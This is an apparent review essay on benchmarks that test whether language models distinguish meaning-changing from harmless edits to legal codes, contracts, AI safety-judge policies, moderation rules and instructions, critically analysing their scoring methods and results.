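A label for a whole provision does not show a lawyer which words to look at. Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs*, introduce LegDiff, a test in which models must mark the altered words as well as classify them. It contains 154 pairs of paragraphs from nine Russian legal codes, before and after real amendments. Two annotators marked each stretch of text that the amendment had altered:

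- A *contradiction* puts an incompatible value in the same place, such as a different deadline.
- An *addition* brings in new information without contradicting the old text.

Software matched the remaining text and labelled it *equivalent*. Claude Opus 4.6 then reworded these passages so that models could not succeed just by looking for identical strings, and people checked the results.

The finished test has 85 contradictions, 111 additions and 262 equivalent pairs. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for this test and for the original paragraphs before Claude reworded them. "Text comparison" is a standard Python tool that treats every replacement as a contradiction and every insertion or deletion as an addition.

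| System | Version of the test | Contradiction | Addition | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Reworded | 29.8 | 72.5 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reworded | 23.2 | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| Text comparison | Reworded | 7.6 | 34.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Original | 44.4 | 70.5 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original | 40.8 | 68.2 | 96.3 |
| Text comparison | Original | 40.2 | 60.2 | 100.0 |

On the reworded test, GPT-5.2's three scores average 51.7 and Opus's average 48.9. The paper prints GPT-5.2's average as 55.65, which does not match its three scores. Both models scored lowest on contradictions. The same was true on a small English version with 44 pairs of paragraphs, where GPT-5.2 scored 27.9 on contradictions and Opus scored 27.3.

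These scores combine failures to identify an edit with failures to mark nearly the same words as the annotators. The test requires a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 between the model's marked words and the annotators' in both the old and the new paragraph. Suppose an edit replaces "must" with "should" in the customer-data clause, and the annotators mark only those two words. A model that marks "must not share" and "should not share" has identified the edit correctly, but its overlap in each paragraph is one word in three, or 0.33, so its answer counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

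Rykov and colleagues rescored GPT-5.2's answers under looser and stricter requirements:

| Required overlap | Contradiction | Addition | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 93.1 |
| 0.50 | 42.6 | 72.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.80 | 29.8 | 72.5 | 52.7 |
| 0.99 | 17.0 | 59.3 | 22.7 |

The low score on equivalent text comes almost entirely from disagreement over where each stretch begins and ends. GPT-5.2 scored 93.1 when a rough overlap was enough, so it seldom labeled a faithful rewording as a change. For contradictions, accepting a rough overlap recovers only 21 of the 70 points that GPT-5.2 lost at the standard setting. The other 49 reflect false alarms and contradictions that it missed, put in another class or marked in quite different places.

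The results on the original paragraphs are more relevant to everyday redlines, in which most of the text stays the same. On these paragraphs, the text-comparison tool came within about four points of GPT-5.2 on contradictions, although it does not analyze meaning. It did well because it treats every replacement as a change in meaning, which was usually correct. Its perfect score on equivalent text suggests that the original paragraphs contained hardly any harmless rewording, and that the harmless edits in the finished test came from Claude. Like *RegTrack*, LegDiff therefore provides little evidence about how models handle the harmless edits that legislators make.

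Its classes also don't separate edits that preserve a rule from edits that change it. Under the annotation guide, an addition can clarify the old text or impose a new condition. "(An email counts as writing)" and "or a court has ordered it" would both be additions to the customer-data clause, so a model could find every addition without being able to tell which ones change the rule.

### Detecting a planted flaw and explaining it

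Researchers can avoid the shortage of suitable amendments by writing their own. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, started with about 1,100 American contracts and produced 7,514 altered copies containing 23,955 planted flaws. Each flaw belongs to one of five types: ambiguity, omission, misused terminology, broken structure or inconsistency. It conflicts either with another part of the contract or with outside law. The researchers made the flaws as follows:

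1. A prompt gave the model Gemini 2.0 Flash a role, such as compliance officer, with a definition of one type of flaw and several examples. One example turns a duty to provide meal breaks into a duty to encourage them.
2. Gemini chose passages in a contract, rewrote them and explained what each change would contradict. For conflicts with outside law, it also had to cite the law and link to an official source.
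3. A second Gemini model read the old and new passages, the explanation and any legal text retrieved from the links. It judged whether the contradiction was strong and meaningful, and the researchers discarded flaws that failed.
4. Three researchers in language processing checked a sample.

In the detection task, models received the original and altered contracts and answered yes or no when asked if there were any discrepancies. On the commercial contracts, the best F1 for any type of flaw was about 65 out of 100. About half the documents were flawed, so always answering yes would have scored about 66. When the planted flaws were ambiguities that conflicted with outside law, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores imply that it answered yes for 92% of the altered contracts and about 95% of the unaltered ones.

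Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct, because real contracts contain discrepancies of their own and the question was not limited to planted ones. It would have been fairer to ask whether the edit changed anybody's obligations, since the original contract could then serve as the baseline.

The explanation task was harder. Models had to point to each flawed passage, explain the problem and, where relevant, cite the law the passage contradicted. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the explanations from 0 to 5. Average grades were mostly around 4 for clarity but ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. No model named the right law more than 14% of the time on average.

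Explanations matter to a lawyer because a bare "yes" doesn't show where to look, and a model can answer "yes" for the wrong reason. This task asked for flaws in a single contract, and an omission is hard to notice without the version that still contains the missing words, so the low grades don't show that models fail to understand edits. All four models were also small or old by late 2026 (the other three were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B).

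### How far people agree on the labels

A model's score means little if people cannot agree on the right answers. The table lists these datasets alongside the environmental rules that Fan and Yao coded.

| Source | Annotators | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Yao | The two authors | Whether an edit was editorial or substantive | κ = 0.82 |
| Yu and colleagues | Three computer scientists, two for each pair | Which of six classes a change belonged to | κ = 0.93 |
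| Rykov and colleagues | Two people proficient in Russian | Which words changed, and how | 71.2% |
| Roy Choudhury and colleagues | Three language-processing researchers | Whether a planted flaw was a real contradiction | κ = 0.97 to 0.99 |

The highest agreement figures come from the easiest questions. Most of the labels in *RegTrack* need no judgment because the two texts are identical. With that mix of classes, a kappa of 0.93 corresponds to roughly 135 disagreements in 4,772 entries. If all of them concerned the 347 altered provisions, the annotators disagreed about more than a third of those provisions. Some disagreements were probably about matching instead, so the true share may be much smaller. The annotators also saw a label suggested by software before choosing their own, which may have drawn them towards the same answer.

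The raters answered yes 98.6% of the time for the planted flaws, so a kappa near 1 means they rejected almost exactly the same few flaws, which is surprising for such a loose question. The lower 71.2% for the Russian codes is not directly comparable, because those annotators had to agree on the words as well as the class, and the figure is not corrected for chance. Fan and Yao's 0.82 is probably the best guide to how closely informed people agree on real edits, since it measures agreement on whether an edit changes the meaning.

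Some projects use a model to select the amendments that matter. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which tests models on recent changes to German law, picks an amended provision at random and prompts a model to confirm that the amendment changed something of substance, such as a right, deadline or amount. If the model wrongly rejects an amendment, the pipeline draws another, but if it wrongly accepts a rewording, a question meant to depend on the new version may have the same answer under both.

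### Results from newer models

Independent results for late-2026 models on contract redlines are hard to find. The nearest evidence is in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which studies AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies commit to testing their models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, the responsible party, the strength of the obligation, what the company must disclose or the consequence of a result. In one revision, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 pace of research with one that refers only to "historical rates".

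Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each coded the same sample of 50 commitments using Zhu's written instructions. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On whether a change was material, one model's alpha against Zhu's final codes was 0.94 and the other's was 1.00. Both scored 0.92 on the outcome of the change, such as whether the commitment was stronger, weaker or gone. These outcome codes are more informative than *RegTrack*'s single label for a change of meaning because they also show whether a rule became stronger or weaker.

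The agreement is not independent proof of accuracy, though, because Zhu was the only person who coded the commitments and did so by correcting an earlier Claude model's first pass. The tested models may share tendencies with that earlier model that influenced the codes they were compared with. Hard cases were also less clear than the sample suggests. When fresh copies of the earlier model recoded 249 disputed rows without seeing the existing codes, they agreed on materiality 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.43. Nearly all those rows were material, so coders who always answered "material" would have agreed about as often.

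Still, these results and DeepSeek's 72 out of 75 suggest that good models detect most changes in meaning when given the right passages side by side. Neither experiment shows how often current models mistake an edit that preserves meaning for one that changes it.

### From a correct label to a correct verdict

A model can label an edit correctly and still misread the new rule. In *RegTrack*, it would get full marks for calling the shipping amendment a change of meaning even if it thought the amendment exempted shipping companies. Zhu's codes would reveal a mistake about the direction of the change, but not one about which companies, ships or dates the new text covers.

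*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In one of its tasks, a model reads two versions of an agreement and some facts, then decides whether the edit changes the answer. A program generates each item and calculates its answer, and a separately written program calculated the same answer for all 600 items. Related items with different right answers are grouped, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers every item correctly, so always answering "changed" scores zero. The company behind the benchmark also ranks its own models on it, which makes the scores less useful than the design. Because a program must calculate every answer, the task cannot include disputes such as whether an emoji counts as writing.

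Research on machine-readable law gives another reason not to infer verdicts from a comparison of texts. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared different encodings of the same law by the decisions they produced. Encodings that used similar concepts disagreed at least as much as encodings that used different ones. The paper suggests applying the same method to a statute before and after an amendment to find unintended consequences. None of these labelling tests does the equivalent for a language model, which is to give it cases that the two versions decide differently and check its verdict under each.

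## Applying a rule after it has been edited

A test of how a model applies an edited rule needs edits that preserve the rule's meaning as well as edits that change it. Suppose an employee shares customer data after the customer agrees by phone, and consider two edits to the customer-data clause. One replaces "must not share" with "are prohibited from sharing", and the other deletes "in writing". The table shows how three imaginary models respond.

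| Model | Harmless rewording (the right verdict stays "violates") | "In writing" dropped (the right verdict becomes "complies") |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rule and always answers "violates" | No flip, right | No flip, wrong |
| Reverses its verdict whenever a word changes | Flip, wrong | Flip, right |
| Applies the rule | No flip, right | Flip, right |

A model that never changes its verdict after an edit would get full marks from a study that used only harmless edits. A model that always reverses its verdict would get full marks from a study that used only distinguishing cases, where the original and edited rules give different verdicts. There are only two verdicts, so reversing a correct one on such a case always gives the correct new one. A study can detect both failures by measuring how often a model's verdict flips on each kind of case, then subtracting the flip rate on harmless edits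 from the flip rate on distinguishing cases. Both of these models then score 0, and a model that applies the rule correctly scores 1.

### Safety judges and reworded policies

Weng and colleagues ran a test with both sides on safety judges. A safety judge is a language model that reads a log of what an AI agent did, together with a written policy, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Developers use these verdicts to compare agents and decide which to release. The policy in the experiment had six criteria. For example, an agent acted unsafely if it shared user data without authorization, or took a consequential step that the user had not verified. The experiment went as follows:

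1. The researchers took 500 logs from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge.
2. A version of GPT-5.4 that was not among the judges rewrote the policy in five ways. Three rewrites were meant to be harmless: changing the syntax, swapping in synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. The other two were meant to change the policy slightly, by weakening "must not" to "should avoid" or by describing safe conduct before unsafe conduct, which can alter the default.
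3. Three people checked the rewrites on the six dimensions. They unanimously accepted 97% of the harmless ones the first time, and the researchers replaced the rest until they passed too.
4. Each judge read each log three times with the original policy, to measure jitter, and once with each rewrite.
5. On 200 logs, each judge also applied a strict policy and a lenient one.

The human check makes this study much more convincing than those that let a model certify the rewrites, but it is a little unclear how many rewrites people checked. The researchers say that people certified every harmless rewrite in the main analysis. Three harmless rewrites for each of 500 logs would make 1,500, but the researchers describe 500 annotated pairs.

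The table gives excess flips (the flip rate minus jitter) for each rewrite, in percentage points. The last column is the flip rate between the strict and lenient policies, without subtracting jitter.

| Judge | Jitter | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | "Should avoid" | Safe conduct first | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 61.5 |
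| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | −2.5 | 3.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 59.0 |

The first four are small, cheap models of the kind developers often use as judges. GPT-5.6-sol was OpenAI's flagship when the researchers tested it. Only GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 logs. The others judged 200 or 300, and Gemini's results exclude 55 of its 300 because its answers were malformed.

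Weng and colleagues report that harmless rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above jitter, the share that flip when a model is given the same prompt again. The 9.1% is DeepSeek's result when the exceptions moved to the front, but Gemini's 10.4% for changed syntax is higher. Without subtracting jitter, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like one of the least stable judges, because it reversed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each harmless rewrite. But it reversed nearly as many when the prompt was unchanged.

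Difficult cases do not explain the excess. Each ASSEBench log has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one, and Weng and colleagues call a log clear if the two agree. On clear logs, the four small judges still had excess flips of 2.7% to 6.5% after harmless rewrites. In one clear log, an agent republished a public-health article on a blog. DeepSeek called this safe in all three runs with the original policy, and again after the change of syntax. When the policy had synonyms or moved exceptions, it called the same conduct unsafe because the agent had not verified that it had permission. Weng and colleagues suggest that putting the exception about authorization first made it more prominent, which seems plausible.

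The size of the effect depends on the policy as well as the judge. When the researchers repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest excess flips of the four small judges (1.1% across the harmless rewrites) to the most (6.1%), while Claude Haiku's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. When they later repeated the test with the original policy, Gemini's rate was 3.2% instead of 7.6%, perhaps because Google had updated the model. Developers therefore can't rely on a single stability figure for a judge across all policies.

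### Do judges react equally to both kinds of edit?

Weng and colleagues' results for the strict and lenient policies contradict their conclusion that judges react to real changes and harmless rewrites "with comparable strength" and cannot tell the two apart. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of the small judges' verdicts, and 397 of the 398 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. Even for Gemini, the judge with the smallest gap between the two kinds of edit, the switch flipped more than three times as many verdicts as the harmless rewrite that flipped the most.

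The claim fits a different comparison, because the judges reacted about equally to the harmless rewrites and the two slight changes, measured by excess flips. Claude Haiku's excess flips averaged 3.6% for the harmless rewrites and were 4.9% and 6.8% for the slight changes. DeepSeek's averaged 3.5% for the harmless rewrites and were −2.5% and 3.0% for the slight changes.

But a weak reaction to a slight change may be correct. The annotators found that 30% of the supposed slight changes had not altered any of the six dimensions. Even a real change of force leaves most verdicts the same, since an agent that breaks into someone's computer acts unsafely whether the policy says "must not" or "should avoid". The study doesn't include correct verdicts for the slightly changed policies, so it can't show how many verdicts should have changed. A better test would use logs for which people agree that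 "must not" and "should avoid" lead to different verdicts.

The strict and lenient policies, however, are an easy test because they also set opposite defaults for doubtful cases. A judge could move in the right direction by following the default, without weighing the criteria. The small judges may also have overreacted. They reversed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on the clear logs, where human labels were the same under ASSEBench's strict and lenient standards. Not all of these reversals are errors, because ASSEBench's standards differ from the policies in the experiment. Still, a shift in the expected direction is only weak evidence that the judges changed the right verdicts.

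### The Policy Invariance Score

To summarise each judge in one number, Weng and colleagues propose the Policy Invariance Score:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4*E* + 0.3(1 − *D*) + 0.3*U*))

*E* is the excess flip rate for harmless rewrites, with negative values counted as 0. *D* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. *U* is the share of all flips after rewrites that the researchers call "unreasonable", meaning the log was clear and the rewrite was harmless. The researchers chose the weights themselves and picked the factor of 5 to spread out the scores.

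GPT-5.6-sol has an *E* of 0, a *D* of 1 and a *U* of 0.31, so its score is 1 − 5 × 0.093, or about 0.54, which counts as "fragile". GPT-5.4-mini has the best score, 0.70, even though harmless rewrites flipped more of its verdicts after subtracting jitter.

GPT-5.6-sol has no excess flips, but 31% of its flips are unreasonable. Both can be true because excess flips are measured as a share of all verdicts after subtracting jitter, while unreasonable flips are measured as a share of flips without subtracting jitter. GPT-5.6-sol reverses about 6% of its verdicts on identical prompts, and such a reversal counts as unreasonable when it happens to follow a harmless rewrite of the policy for a clear log.

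Pure noise would produce a larger share of unreasonable flips than the 31% observed. Three of the five rewrites were harmless, and two-thirds of the relevant logs were clear if GPT-5.6-sol had the same mix of logs as the other judges with 200 logs. Flips scattered evenly would therefore be unreasonable 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of the time. So the 31% is no evidence that wording affects this judge, although it does show that the judge is noisy.

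The same calculation gives 30% for GPT-5.4-mini because only half of its relevant logs were clear, so part of its better score comes from an easier mix of logs. DeepSeek, at 43%, is the only one of the five judges above its expected share.

GPT-5.6-sol's excess flips are negative because the study takes the majority of the three runs on the original policy as a log's original verdict, and a majority varies less than a single run. If a judge gives one verdict 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. Subtracting the disagreement between single runs therefore slightly overcorrects for this noise. For noisy judges, the true effect of a rewrite may be a little larger than the table shows.

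Scoring by the share of flips also gives odd results in extreme cases. If a judge reversed one verdict in a thousand, and that one was on a clear log after a harmless rewrite, *U* would be 1 and the judge would score 0. *D* does not depend on how many verdicts move when the policy becomes lenient, so a judge that moved one verdict would do as well as one that moved a hundred. The separate figures are more useful than the score, and Weng and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both.

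Neither the score nor the flip rate measures accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a judge called an agent unsafe in every run under the original policy, although the agent had correctly refused an illegal request. Moving the policy's exceptions changed the verdict to "safe". The paper counts this change as a measurement failure, and the wording shouldn't have mattered, but the new verdict appears to be correct.

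### Old and new versions of Thai statutes

*NitiBench+* uses real amendments rather than rewrites made for an experiment. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) questions drawn from Thai court decisions, along with the sections of law that the court had relied on. Each model answered three times with the text in force on the date of the decision and three times with the current text. Three other language models compared the answers with the court's decision and graded them from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use.

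| Kind of amendment | Questions | Average loss from reading the current text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the rule that decides the question | 428 | 0.45 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Changed only the wording | 331 | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

The loss of 0.45 is partly a good sign, because a model that correctly applies an amended rule may reach a different answer from a court that applied the old one, and the benchmark counts that answer as wrong. If a model ignored the rule's text, its score would not drop in either row.

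An amendment to the law on divorce changed only the wording. The 1976 text divided marital property equally between "the man and the woman", and the 2025 text divides it equally between the spouses. The question in a 2014 case was whether two plots of land were marital property that had to be split in half, and the answer is the same under both texts.

The 1941 text of the bankruptcy law protected good-faith buyers of property from the effects of "the two preceding sections". The amended text of 1999 protects them only from section 115. In a 1996 case, a court had cancelled a sale under section 114. The old text also covered that section, so replacing the cross-reference removed good-faith buyers' protection in cases like this one.

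The size of an amendment had little effect on scores unless the rule changed. The researchers measured size as the share of three-letter sequences that the old and new texts did not have in common. Wording-only amendments, small or large, moved the average score by no more than 0.05. Larger changes to a rule lowered the score more than smaller ones, and rule changes were usually larger than wording-only amendments, with a median size of 0.34 against 0.10. The researchers therefore slightly overstate their finding when they write that size does not predict the drop in score. It does to some extent, mainly because large amendments are more likely to change the rule.

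It is unclear who decided which amendments changed the rule. In the main text, the researchers write that they labelled the questions by hand. In a table caption, they write that "the judge", their usual name for the language models that grade the answers, labelled them. The two printed examples also come with a judge's reasons.

If a model did the labelling, its random mistakes would pull the two averages together and make the contrast look smaller than it is, which would not be a serious problem. Mistakes it shared with the tested models would be worse. Suppose they all overlook a certain kind of change, such as an altered cross-reference. The labelling model would put that amendment in the wording-only group, the tested models would answer the same way under both texts, and the average loss would stay at zero. The result would look like perfect invariance to rewording, but it would be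 partly due to the tested models missing a change in meaning.

The grades also measure legal reasoning, not just verdicts. Across all 759 amended questions, the models reached the court's verdict 59.2% of the time with the old text and 57.6% with the current text. Among answers that agreed with the court, the average grade fell from 5.12 to 4.83, so much of the loss came from worse legal reasoning in answers with the right verdict. An amendment can change a rule that matters to a question without reversing the answer, so the 0.45 doesn't show how often models changed a verdict when they should have.

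### What an average of zero can hide

The average of 0.00 for wording-only amendments is reassuring for someone who wants to know whether rewording makes models worse overall. It does not show that individual answers stayed the same, because gains and losses can cancel. If *g* answers out of *n* go from wrong to right after an edit and *l* go from right to wrong, then:

change in accuracy = (*g* − *l*) / *n*

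flip rate = (*g* + *l*) / *n*

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly under a rule's old wording. After an edit that doesn't change the rule's meaning, it gets eight of those wrong but gets eight others right. Its accuracy is still 60%, but 16% of its answers have changed. This matters to a tenant whose claim is among the 16, even if an analyst who only wants the average can ignore it.

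Weng and colleagues found some cancellation of this kind when they added irrelevant notes, such as a version number and a review date, to the safety policy. GPT-5.4-mini changed 16 of its 200 verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe" and five the other way. The total number of unsafe verdicts therefore rose by 5.5 percentage points, although 10.5% of verdicts flipped. With Gemini, five verdicts flipped but the total changed by only one. These figures include some flips caused by jitter. Across the four small judges, however, 35 flips went towards "unsafe" and only eight towards "safe", so jitter is unlikely to explain them all. The official-looking notes may have made the policy seem stricter.

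Individual answers in *NitiBench+* could still be changing in opposite directions and cancelling out, despite the narrow interval around the average. The average pools 331 questions, 13 models and three attempts, or nearly 13,000 answers under each text, so it can be very precise even if many individual answers change. Because there were three attempts, one could check this better by counting how often a verdict differs between the old and new wording, and subtracting how often it differs between two attempts with the same wording.

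### Image moderation under changed policies

Online platforms need models that can apply a new policy when the rules change. Rules also differ between platforms, so a medical website may allow a picture that a children's app has to block. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with PolicyShiftBench, which pairs each of 265 images with an average of 7.55 different prompts. Every prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk, such as nudity, violence or private information. The model has to block the image if it breaks any of them.

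To get consistent labels, the researchers determined what was in each image separately from whether a policy allowed it. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon or had a medical context, and the researchers used the majority answer. A program then applied each policy to those answers. All but three of the images have to be blocked under some policies and allowed under others, so a model can't succeed by learning which images look dangerous. People also judged the prompts without seeing the labels, and their judgments matched the labels 88% to 90% of the time.

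The benchmark's paired score, called the Policy Shift Score, works in three steps:

1. Group the prompts that have the same image and test the same type of risk.
2. Within each group, list every pair of prompts with different correct answers.
3. Give credit for a pair only if the model gets both answers right. The group's score is the share of pairs with credit, and the final score is the average over groups.

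For example, take an anatomical drawing of a naked body and four imaginary policies:

| Policy | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's app | Block | Block | Block |
| Advertising network | Block | Block | Block |
| Medical school | Allow | Block | Block |
| Museum | Allow | Allow | Block |

In four pairs, the two policies have different correct answers, since each of the two policies that block the drawing can be paired with each of the two that allow it. Model A gets both answers right in the two pairs that include the museum, so its paired score is 50%. Its accuracy is 75% and its F1 for blocking is 0.80. Model B blocks everything, which gives it an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.67 but a paired score of 0.

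Real models show the same contrast. The table averages results over both policies like those used to train the researchers' own model and policies that were new to it. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a model built for moderation | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
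| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained for this task | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it almost never gets both halves of a pair right. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, for a paired score of 25. GuardReasoner and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both score lower. A score under 25 suggests that a model mostly gives the same answer about an image regardless of the policy, which guarantees one error in every pair.

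These models are no longer the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to the newest models' performance. The gap between F1 and the paired score matters more, because it shows that a model can get a respectable F1 while ignoring the policy.

The benchmark mainly tests sensitivity to changes in meaning. Its policies differ in substance, and it does not compare each one with a rewording that means the same thing, so a model that reacts to irrelevant details of wording might still do well. Each prompt also contains several policies, so a mistake could come from the influence of another rule rather than the one that changed.

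### Training models to follow the policy

A moderation model trained under a single policy can learn that certain content is bad without reading the policy. *CoPE*, a 2025 paper on a small text-moderation model of the same name, describes a remedy called contradictory example training. The training data repeats the same content under slightly different policies that require opposite labels. For example, one policy might ban all insults and another only insults about religion. A post that calls a politician an idiot breaks the first policy but complies with the second. Because the correct label changes with the policy, the model can't reduce its errors by memorizing the post and has to read the policy.

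Song and colleagues used a similar idea to train PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. The first stage in effect trained for invariance, using 3,000 examples in which the order of the policies and their identifying labels varied at random. This discourages shortcuts such as "the third policy is usually the one that matters". The second stage trained for sensitivity, using matched pairs in which the image and the type of risk stayed the same but one policy blocked the image and the other allowed it.

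Ordinary training would treat the two halves of a pair as separate questions. Song and colleagues added a penalty that compares them:

*L* = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block) − *s*(allow)])

Here *s*(block) and *s*(allow) are how strongly the model leans towards "unsafe" under the policies that block and allow the image, and *m* is the gap the researchers want between them. If *m* is 1 and the two values are 2.0 and 1.7, the gap is only 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7. The penalty disappears once the gap reaches 1. A model that leans about equally towards "unsafe" under both policies is therefore penalised, however strongly it leans.

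The results illustrate why training also needs both kinds of edit. For the larger of two versions, varying the order and labels raised the average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered the paired score on new policies by 9.7. Training on matched pairs then raised the paired score on new policies from 57.5 to 70.4, but lowered it on familiar kinds of policy from 83.1 to 73.8.

The second stage improved the larger model only with the penalty, which compares the two halves of each pair. The model's F1 was 72.9 before this stage and 76.9 after it, but training on the same extra data without the penalty lowered F1 to 59.2.

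On new policies, the trained model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, had a higher paired score than Gemini 3 Flash Preview (70.4 against 55.9) but was right less often (69.9% of the time against 78.3%). A platform that mostly wants to make fewer mistakes overall might prefer Gemini, while one that often changes its policies might care more about whether decisions change with them.

Training on opposite labels also carries a risk that these results do not rule out. If nearly every edit in the training data reverses the label, a model could learn that any unfamiliar phrase signals a different answer. An obvious precaution is to add harmless rewordings of each policy with the same label, and have people check them. Shuffling the policies partly reduces this risk, but it does not teach a model that "must not share" and "are prohibited from sharing" mean the same thing.

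### Small edits to ordinary instructions

Similar problems arise when people give a chatbot simple instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, also from 2025, built on IFEval, a popular test of requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Leading models had come close to full marks on it. The paper added "cousin prompts", which make a closely related request with small differences in phrasing, framing or detail, and counted a model as reliable on a request only if it succeeded on the whole family of cousins. Across 46 models, performance fell by as much as 61.8%.

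Some of that drop comes from the stricter way of counting. A model that succeeds on each prompt 95% of the time, with failures scattered at random, would succeed on all ten prompts only about 60% of the time, even if the wording made no difference. As with the safety judges, repeating one prompt ten times and comparing the result with the result for ten cousin prompts would separate the effect of wording from the effect of stricter counting.

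Countable requirements make it easy to find cases where two versions of a rule give different verdicts. "At least 300 words" and "no fewer than 300 words" are the same rule, and "more than 300 words" differs from them only for a text of exactly 300 words. A model that writes 350 words satisfies all three, so its success doesn't show that it noticed the change. A model that writes 290 may have understood the rule but miscounted. A more informative test is to give the model a text, state that it has exactly 300 words, and ask whether it complies with each version. The correct answer is yes for the first two and no for the third.

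## Clarifying edits, and edits elsewhere in the rulebook

Some edits are hard to classify even for a reader who understands every word of both versions. An edit may settle a question the old text left open, as "(an email counts as writing)" does in the customer-data clause. An edit elsewhere in the rulebook can also change how people or models read a clause whose own wording stays the same.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) examines the requirements for a kidney dialysis machine. One requirement sets a threshold for detecting air at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets another for "200 to 400 mL/min". The text leaves open which threshold applies at exactly 200 mL/min. Changing the second range to start at "more than 200" would settle that case without affecting any other.

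In the experiment, a model translated each of 64 requirements into logic five times, and a solver checked whether the translations were equivalent. For 12 requirements they were not. After an automated round of clarification, the translations of each requirement agreed, but they may not match what the engineers intended.

### Was it always the rule?

A drafter cannot foresee every such case. *Causal Artificial Intelligence in Legal Language Processing* recounts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this uncertainty the "open texture" of law and thought it was a drawback that comes with using general words.

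Suppose a customer emails "fine by me", an employee relies on that to share the customer's data, and the firm then adds "(an email does not count as writing)" to the clause. The drafter insists that nothing has changed, because the clause was always meant to secure a signed record, which an email is not, and an employee doesn't acquire a right by guessing wrong about a vague word. Also, if every explanation of a rule counted as a new rule, drafters would have a reason never to explain their rules.

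The employee replies that people could follow only the text they had, and that many offices count emails as writing. Before the edit, this was a reasonable defence. If it gave the employee a 50% chance of winning the dispute, the edit took that chance away.

The drafter's argument works only if there was a settled intention, and often there wasn't. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ambiguous statute can be easier to pass, because each supporter can read their preferred meaning into it. Diplomats leave clauses open for the same reason. If half the drafters thought emails counted and half didn't, the new sentence adopts one side's view instead of stating what they all meant.

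The employee's argument has a limit too. A careful lawyer, asked on the day the email arrived, would have answered "unclear", so the edit did not reverse a settled verdict. By the definition used here, the edit is neither meaning-preserving nor meaning-changing. It seems unfair to punish the employee for missing a sentence that did not exist yet, but staff need to know about it from now on, and a reviewer who files the edit under "rewording" may never tell them.

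Many datasets have no label for clarifying edits. *NitiBench+*, for example, has only two labels, so a clarification must count as either a change of rule or a change of wording.

### Why a model may miss a clarification

A reader who sees only one meaning in the old text cannot recognise a clarification. The table shows how three readers would classify two opposite additions to the customer-data clause.

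| Added words | Reader who sees both readings | Reader who assumes emails count | Reader who assumes they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(an email counts as writing)" | Clarification | Rewording | Change |
| "(an email does not count as writing)" | Clarification | Change | Rewording |

A simple test is to give a model each addition in a separate prompt and see whether it calls one harmless and the other a change. If it does, it has answered the open question itself, probably implicitly.

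*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) provides indirect evidence. Models read programming requirements, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and had to report and explain any ambiguity. They often noticed that something was unclear, but the rate at which they located the problem rarely exceeded 23%. A model that can't point to the unclear words will struggle to recognise the edit that fixes them. The models included Claude 3.5, so current ones may do better.

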